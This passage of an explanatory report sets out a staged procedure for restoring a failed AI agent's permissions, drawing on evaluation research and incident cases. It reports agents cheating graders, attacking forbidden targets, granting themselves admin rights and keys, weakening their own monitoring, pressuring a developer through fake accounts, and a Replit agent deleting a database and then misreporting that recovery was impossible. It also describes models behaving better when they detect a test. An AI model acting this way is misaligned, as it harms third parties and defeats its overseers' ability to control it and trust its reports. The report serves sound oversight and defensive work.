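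OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while the newer Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks honestly. In a separate office-work test, each run began just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try a similar command again, or exploit a misconfigured setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and reports that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

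The fall from 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra is strong evidence that Astra is less likely to cheat in this situation, unless OpenAI ran only a handful of tests. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how close Astra's true rate is to zero. If Astra made no attempts to cheat in 30 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%, while no attempts in 3,000 tests would lower that limit to 0.1%.

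OpenAI points out that the figures describe models without cybersecurity safeguards, not normal use, so the 56% should not be read as the chance that a customer's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol will attack something. The test could also make Astra look safer than it is, because OpenAI designed it around a known incident and paid special attention to the same kind of behaviour when developing Astra. Astra may have learned to respect limits generally, or only in situations that look like this one, and a test modelled on the last failure cannot show which.

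The comparison is also between two models, so it supports replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra for this kind of work but does not show a model passing after it misbehaved and was repaired. OpenAI has not published a honeypot result for the internal model that did most of the damage.

### Recognising a test

A model may work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better for that reason. This possibility weakens all these tests. Morita's patients also knew they were under observation (Suzuki wondered whether his damp little room was a test), but a patient who pretended to work for two months was, in effect, working. An agent, by contrast, could behave well through every test and change once it received real access.

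Models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. The study tested models from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

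Models can behave better when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test, and the researchers found that believing they were being tested itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement therefore came from models noticing the test, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

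The same uncertainty came up in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

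Newer models behaved better when tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models had realised they were being evaluated. An operator would have the same problem interpreting a repaired agent's good behaviour, with far fewer specialists to help.

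The Mythos 5 case also shows how a small number of test runs can mislead. The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, a high rate for behaviour of this kind. Even so, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Thinking that a situation is a test does not always improve behaviour. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes nothing is real may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*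 (2026).

OpenAI's agents show a third possibility, in which a model acts on a mistaken belief about what the test checks. Some of them had read the paper and code behind ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had found each answer, not only whether it was right. Most already had the right answer by cheating. They went on attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days, to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not make, and their scores did not improve.

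### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence of this kind to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has discovered. It offers four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. According to the report, each argument alone shows only that such a fault is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

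Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a seriously misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing the behaviour tests and a 30% chance of escaping notice in everyday use. If the two are independent, it has a 9% chance of doing both. If the skill that gets it past the tests also keeps it from being noticed at work, the chance could be as high as 30%, in which case the record of everyday use adds no evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from both earlier and current models.

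METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

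When an operator restores an agent's permissions, it matters whether the agent's record is clean because it would not do harm or because it could not. If it could not, the record stops being relevant once the operator gives it more tools, as happens at every new stage. A refund agent that has only written drafts, for example, has never had the chance to misdirect a payment.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details in response to Anthropic's comments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already raised the possibility that misaligned reasoning could escape Anthropic's evaluations.

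Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, thinks the whole field has this problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

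### Why testing still helps

Testing a repaired agent is still useful, because evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol may well have been able to detect a honeypot, but it still attacked the forbidden targets in more than half the tests. That result would give an operator an excellent reason to keep the agent's permissions restricted, whether or not it had detected the test.

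Passing a varied set of tests is stronger evidence of good behaviour than passing many similar ones. Fifty versions of the same honeypot tend to miss the same faults, and an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Tests that differ in the task, the tools, the length of the job and the presence of other agents are harder to recognise as a group and more likely to include the circumstance that triggers the fault. They are also closer to the independent trials that the 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes, though nobody can be sure how close.

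A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions can't. When OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the grader, their reasoning was highly explicit about it. None of the attempts OpenAI found had altered the records that its graders and monitors used, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, in which case the operator can discount a good result. And it can expose a near miss, such as an agent that considered a forbidden payment and dropped the idea only because the tool was broken.

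This advantage may not last, because a model could reason less openly in future or leave out the part that matters.

Monitoring an agent in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests because the cases are real. It also accumulates the large number of cases needed for the statistics. A shop would never write 30,000 test refunds, but at 2,000 a month it would process that many real ones in fifteen months. But the failures are real too. An operator can responsibly learn this way about small, reversible mistakes, such as a £12 refund to the wrong customer, but not about whether an agent will break into another company. Permissions that would allow faults that serious have to stay limited by something other than the agent's record.

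## What would a workable staged restoration look like?

The four-stage procedure below lets the refund agent regain permission to make small payments based on its record, but keeps fixed limits on larger ones. It was devised for this comparison. No company or standards body has published it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It draws on Morita's order of activities, the concussion rules, the existing tier schemes and OpenAI's experience, and its numbers are for the shop's refund agent.

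### Before the first stage

When the shop discovers the forty payments, it should block the agent at the payment system and the mail server, outside the agent's own software. It should then save the exact model version, instructions, memory, tool settings and logs, along with the emails the agent was handling, before anyone starts repairs. If an operator uses automatic reinstallation, as in AWS's scheme, without first saving the failed version, nobody may be able to examine that version.

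*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the standard guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a conflict between recovering quickly and watching an attacker for longer to learn more. Waiting can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems. An agent's operator can mostly avoid this conflict by stopping the live agent at once and running the saved copy in a sandbox.

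NIST also advises checking systems that nobody yet suspects for signs of the incident, since a superficial search can miss parts of it that are still active elsewhere. For the shop, that means checking every copy of the refund agent and any other agent on the same model.

### Finding the cause

With the saved copy, the shop can replay the incident and change one thing at a time. Staff might run the agent on the original email twenty times, then another twenty with the hidden text removed. They could test a repaired payment tool, a smaller set of permissions and a different model in the same way.

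| Cause | What the replays would show | Main response | Does staging help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside manipulation | The agent stops failing when staff remove the hidden text | Filter the mail and limit what a successful attack could do | Yes, to test the filter against new attacks |
| Excessive permissions | The agent still makes the mistake, but can no longer do damage once staff remove a permission it did not need | Remove that permission permanently | No |
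| Faulty software | Other models fail too, until engineers repair the tool | Repair the tool and add a permanent test | A little |
| The model's own disposition | The agent fails with clean emails and working tools, while other models rarely do | Retrain or replace the model | Yes, after the repair |

Suppose the payment tool paid the customer but reported a failure, so the agent tried again thirty-nine times. Engineers can reproduce that fault on demand, correct the tool and confirm that the fault is gone, so weeks of supervised drafting would add very little.

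Excessive permissions shouldn't be restored either. If the agent never needed to pay more than £50, the shop should keep the lower limit permanently instead of making the agent earn back the higher one.

Manipulation is harder to rule out, because a filter may stop the attack that succeeded and miss the next one. Staging lets the shop test new attacks on the agent while it can do little harm. But the agent will always have to read email from strangers, which is a good reason to require approval for large payments permanently.

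Staging is most useful after engineers have retrained or replaced a model whose own tendencies caused the incident, because a few successful tests cannot rule out an occasional fault. Retiring the model is better if it keeps failing after repairs, or if it tampered with the records staff would use to judge it.

Incidents often have several causes. OpenAI describes an agent that, during training, had to publish a post on a local social media site with a specific last-updated time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. The task was faulty and the browser had far too much access, but the model also looked for a way around the obstacle, and training then rewarded it for succeeding. Repairing the interface would have prevented this incident without changing the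 model's tendency to look for workarounds.

In joint guidance on securing agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory for investigations. This method looks for causes in how people, software and rules interact as well as in single broken parts, so it suits cases like the social media post. If the shop still can't reproduce or explain its failure, it should assume the model's disposition is at fault and keep strict limits on payments.

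### The four stages

The shop has to decide in advance what counts as a serious error, in this case a draft or payment that would send money to the wrong person or pay the same refund twice. It treats attempts to get round a limit as a separate category and tolerates none, even if they fail.

| | 1. Replay | 2. Reading and drafting | 3. Limited actions | 4. Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Simulated tools only | Read the records for each request and write drafts in a separate folder | Make up to 50 payments a day of up to £50 each, with approval for every one | Pay up to £50 alone, with approval above that and a daily limit |
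| Tests | The incident, variations on it, honeypot tests and old requests | Live requests, with difficult cases added | Live payments, with planted errors to check the approvers | Continuous monitoring and occasional honeypot tests |
| Exit criterion | A written cause, and a repair that passes every replay | 1,500 varied drafts with no serious error | 1,500 payments with no serious error, and a clean monthly bank check | Three clean monthly bank checks, after which the incident closes but the limits stay |
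| Who approves | The head of the investigation and an engineer who did not make the repair | The manager responsible for customers' losses | The same manager and the head of security | The same two people, in writing |
| Return rule | Any repeat of the incident: back to diagnosis | Serious error or attempt to get round a limit: stage 1 | The same, with repeated minor errors leading to stage 2 | The same, with repeated minor errors leading to stage 3 |

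The first stage can be short because replays concentrate on the situation that caused the trouble. If the original email made the unrepaired agent fail half the time, ten clean replays would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 attempts:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

That is strong evidence about only one email, so the shop also needs versions with different wording, in other languages, and with the hidden text in an attachment. Old requests are useful too, because staff have already decided them and the shop can compare the agent's answers with the staff's decisions.

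In the second stage the agent handles real work, but its drafts have no effect until staff act on them. For at least some requests, staff should reach their own decision before they look at the draft. Otherwise they may go along with it, and the shop would be measuring how persuasive the agent's drafts are rather than how sound they are.

The third stage adds the payment tool, which can fail in ways that drafts wouldn't reveal, such as paying twice after a slow connection. A person must still approve every payment. The agent starts paying small refunds by itself only in the fourth stage, so it regains autonomy after it regains permission to pay. The model, instructions and software stay unchanged from the first stage onwards.

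### How many runs the refund agent needs

Suppose the shop can tolerate a serious error in at most one refund in 500. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, it needs:

*n* = 3 ÷ (1/500) = 1,500 clean runs

The drafting stage would take 7.5 days at 200 requests a day, and the third stage would take 30 days to reach 1,500 payments at 50 a day.

The tolerated error rate should depend on how much money an error could lose. The shop handles 1,000 refunds in a five-day week, so an agent at the tolerated rate would make about two serious errors a week. If payments are capped at £50, those errors would cost at most about £100 a week on average. With a £500 cap, they could cost £1,000. To keep the loss down to £100 with the higher cap, the shop would have to show that the error rate was below one in 5,000, which would take 15,000 clean runs, or 75 days of drafting. Keeping a person to approve the large refunds would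 be much cheaper.

The criterion will also hold back some good agents. An agent that makes a serious error in one refund in 5,000, a tenth of the rate the shop allows, still has about a 26% chance of making at least one in 1,500 runs. If that happens, the shop should investigate the error, keep the earlier runs on file and start a new count, even if the error was probably bad luck. The shop can instead decide beforehand to allow one error and require about 2,370 runs in total, which would take nearly 12 days.

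All these figures hold only if staff notice every serious error. If they catch only half of the errors planted to test them, the shop needs 3,000 apparently clean drafts, which would take 15 days.

### Why variety matters more than the calendar

Seven and a half days have no special value, because a shop could learn more by running 1,500 old requests through its agent overnight, chosen from every month of the past year, than by waiting a week in which most customers were returning the same faulty kettle. If the live requests came in batches of ten similar cases, with a correlation of 0.5 within each batch, the shop would need about 8,250 drafts to get as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones provide, which would take 41 days.

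The shop can choose a better mixture of drafts, for example by making sure that 300 of the 1,500 involve missing orders, where an agent might invent a way to pay. If it finds no serious errors among them, the upper limit on the failure rate for missing orders is 1%, compared with 0.2% for the whole set. The shop can then see which kind of work it knows least about and keep requiring approval for it even in the fourth stage.

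For a smaller business, collecting enough live drafts can take too long. At five refunds a day, 1,500 drafts would take 300 days. Such a business would do better to test the agent on old and invented requests, then have a person approve every payment indefinitely.

A minimum time is still useful when mistakes take a while to discover. A customer who receives somebody else's refund may not complain, and the shop may not notice until it compares its accounts with the monthly bank statement. The third stage therefore has to include a full monthly check, however quickly the agent reaches 1,500 payments. The minimum should be roughly the longest time that an error normally stays hidden. A shop that doesn't know this should look at its past errors before choosing a number.

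Some faults also need time to develop. An agent that keeps notes may behave well until it has collected a month of misleading ones. The shop can speed this up by loading old notes into a test copy, but it can't predict everything the agent will write down.

### Sending an agent back

A demotion should happen automatically, before anyone has proved what went wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. The refund agent might lose its payment permission if it paid one customer twice in an hour, tried to use a tool not on its list, or asked another agent to pay. Uncertainty should be a reason to stop, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

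Automatic rules will produce false alarms. If staff check and find nothing wrong, the agent should return within hours to the stage it was in, with its record intact. If every alarm sets the shop back six weeks, staff will be tempted to turn the alarms off.

| What happened | Where the agent goes | What happens to its record |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Back to the same stage after a check | It stays |
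| One minor mistake, such as an unclear letter | Nowhere | The mistake goes into the record |
| Repeated minor mistakes | Back one stage | The count restarts for that kind of work |
| Serious error | Stage 1 | The count restarts after the repair |
| Attempt to get round a limit | Stage 1 | All counts restart, and staff check every copy |
| Repeat of the original incident | Diagnosis | The shop drops its explanation of the cause |
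| Another repeat after a second repair | Retirement or a permanent limit | It stays on file for any successor |

How far back the agent should go after a failure depends partly on the danger, as it does after a concussion, and partly on which of the shop's earlier conclusions the failure undermines. A badly worded letter is no reason to doubt 1,000 correct payments. An attempt to use a forbidden tool does cast doubt on earlier good behavior, because the agent may have behaved well only for lack of an opportunity to do otherwise. If the original incident happens again, the shop misunderstood the cause or failed to fix it, and more practice at an easier stage would not help with either.

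### Copies, keys and other agents

Taking away the refund agent's password may leave it other ways in. In June, agents with administrator access to OpenAI's package service created two administrator accounts of their own. On 9 July, after the service had been rebuilt, agents obtained year-long digital passes to it. An operator therefore has to look for accounts and keys an agent created or copied, as well as those it was supposed to have.

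Shared credentials, like the login to OpenAI's package service, make this harder because revoking one affects every job that uses it. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, setting an expiry time for any permission that one agent passes to another, and recording who granted what. If the refund agent had let a messaging agent send apologies to customers, the shop could see from the record which permission to withdraw next.

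The shop should withdraw the permission from every copy with the same model and setup, then give it back to any copies that the diagnosis clears. A large operator needs to be able to do this quickly. OpenAI took more than a week to find every running copy of its main research model, and it is building tools that let staff stop tests by type of job, agent or task.

Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or the network barriers around them. Otherwise, a demoted agent could undo its demotion once it found the setting.

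### Harm that a demotion cannot undo

Moving the refund agent back to stage 1 does not recover any money. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, makes the same point about records, transactions and later work an agent has already affected. To repair them, staff may have to reconstruct everything the agent did, in order. In a theCUBE Research survey that Faye reports on, 11 of 25 technology and security leaders acknowledged gaps in their ability to do this.

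Some harm is permanent, such as when an email reaches the wrong person, who cannot unread it (an example from Vanlightly's *Remediation*). Other harm is reversible only if somebody prepared for it. Vanlightly suggests borrowing methods from databases, such as logging each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, and making backups that the agent can read but not change. AWS similarly records the state before each action so that staff can restore it.

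The shop can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If approved refunds waited in a queue for 24 hours, staff could cancel a mistaken batch before the money left. The delay would annoy some customers, but that is much better than trying to recover forty payments from a stranger.

Where no such delay is possible, a person should approve the action in advance. The joint guidance calls for this when an error would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. It says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

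An agent that has just failed should not be in charge of repairing the damage. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and lost the files one by one as it tried to move them there. When asked to undo this, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. It could not repair the damage because it still believed the folder existed, the same mistake that had caused the loss.

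In another case that Vanlightly retells, a Replit agent deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered his data. An operator should use backups and logs to work out what was damaged, and check the agent's account against them.

### Monitoring that the agent cannot change

A return rule is useless if the agent can switch off its trigger. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of its agents weakening their own monitoring.

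The joint guidance gives an invented example of how this could happen without any scheming by the agent. A company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the employee.

To prevent this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping agents in areas where they have no permission to write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against the system's own records. For the shop, the simplest independent record is the bank's list of payments, which the agent can't edit.

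Monitoring should also fail safely. If the log stops arriving, the gateway should stop passing on the agent's payments until somebody finds out why. A broken monitor looks much like a disabled one at first, but the shop can stop the agent without knowing which it has.

### What staging costs

If staff need five minutes to decide a refund themselves, the 1,500 requests in the drafting stage would take up to 125 hours. In the third stage, approving 1,500 payments at a minute each would take another 25 hours. Staff would also have to use the agent's drafts to pay the other 4,500 refunds that arrive during those 30 days, which at perhaps two minutes each would take 150 hours. The whole restoration would take about 300 hours of staff time, not counting the investigation.

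This may be worthwhile for a busy shop that depends on the agent, but many others would have a strong reason to install a clean, tested version instead, though a replacement needs some testing too. An operator can reduce the burden by doing more in the first stage, where running old requests takes few resources. The operator can also give back harmless permissions early, such as looking up opening hours, so that the agent doesn't have to wait six weeks for them.

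Reviewers are the weakest part of the procedure. Faye describes a survey of 25 leaders, 19 of whom had agents in real use. All 19 kept people involved in high-risk actions, but only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an AI incident. The survey was small, so the proportions are rough. Still, companies seem to rely heavily on approvals they have not tested under realistic conditions.

If an agent makes a serious error once in 500 payments, an approver who checks 50 payments a day would see one about every ten working days. On all the other days, every payment should be approved, so approvers would probably stop reading carefully. Planting one or two false payments a day gives them something to find. If they miss too many, the shop should extend the stage instead of blaming the agent.

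Managers will also feel pressure to promote the agent early, because the refund backlog grows every day that the agent only writes drafts, while the incident that waiting is meant to prevent may never happen. The shop should write down the exit criterion before each stage begins, and someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should approve the move. If managers promote the agent before it meets the criterion, they should record an exception and keep the payment limits low. Going too slowly is risky too, because frustrated staff may hand the work to another agent that nobody has tested.

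### What standards and laws require

Standard incident-response guidance sets conditions for returning a system to service. NIST recommends correcting the root causes before production use, and checking that the restoration was correct and adequate before putting a system back online. Under this guidance, operators should restore essential services in the appropriate order, monitor them afterwards, and declare the recovery over only when it meets set criteria. In an article on its 2016 recovery guide, NIST notes that a system "may be brought back online in stages".

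These recommendations fit the four stages well, but they address computer systems in general. The checks they describe, such as looking for signs of an intruder in restored files, would not detect a model's tendency to cheat when a task is blocked. The agencies' joint guidance is specific to agents and advises reducing their autonomy and access after failures, but it doesn't specify what an agent must do to regain them.

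Laws on reporting AI incidents demand less. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's rules, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027 and set a normal deadline of 72 hours.

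In both states, the report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include a cause or a repair. These reporting rules would allow a developer to file the report and return the model to use the same day.

Most agent incidents would not meet California's definition, which covers certain events that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Forty mistaken refunds would not qualify. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so if it qualified at all, it would probably be under the deception category.

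The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires more after a serious incident, though only for systems the law classes as high-risk. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later search for the causes. This is similar to saving the agent before repairing it. National authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. They could presumably require changes before the system returns, but the article sets no test that the system must pass.

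These duties also won't apply for some time. The EU has postponed most high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when the deal on the amendments was still provisional. The European Commission had also not yet published its final guidance on Article 73, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

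California's law may offer the most practical way to make a restoration procedure binding. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents. A developer that put its exit criteria and return rule into that framework would have a legal duty to follow them.
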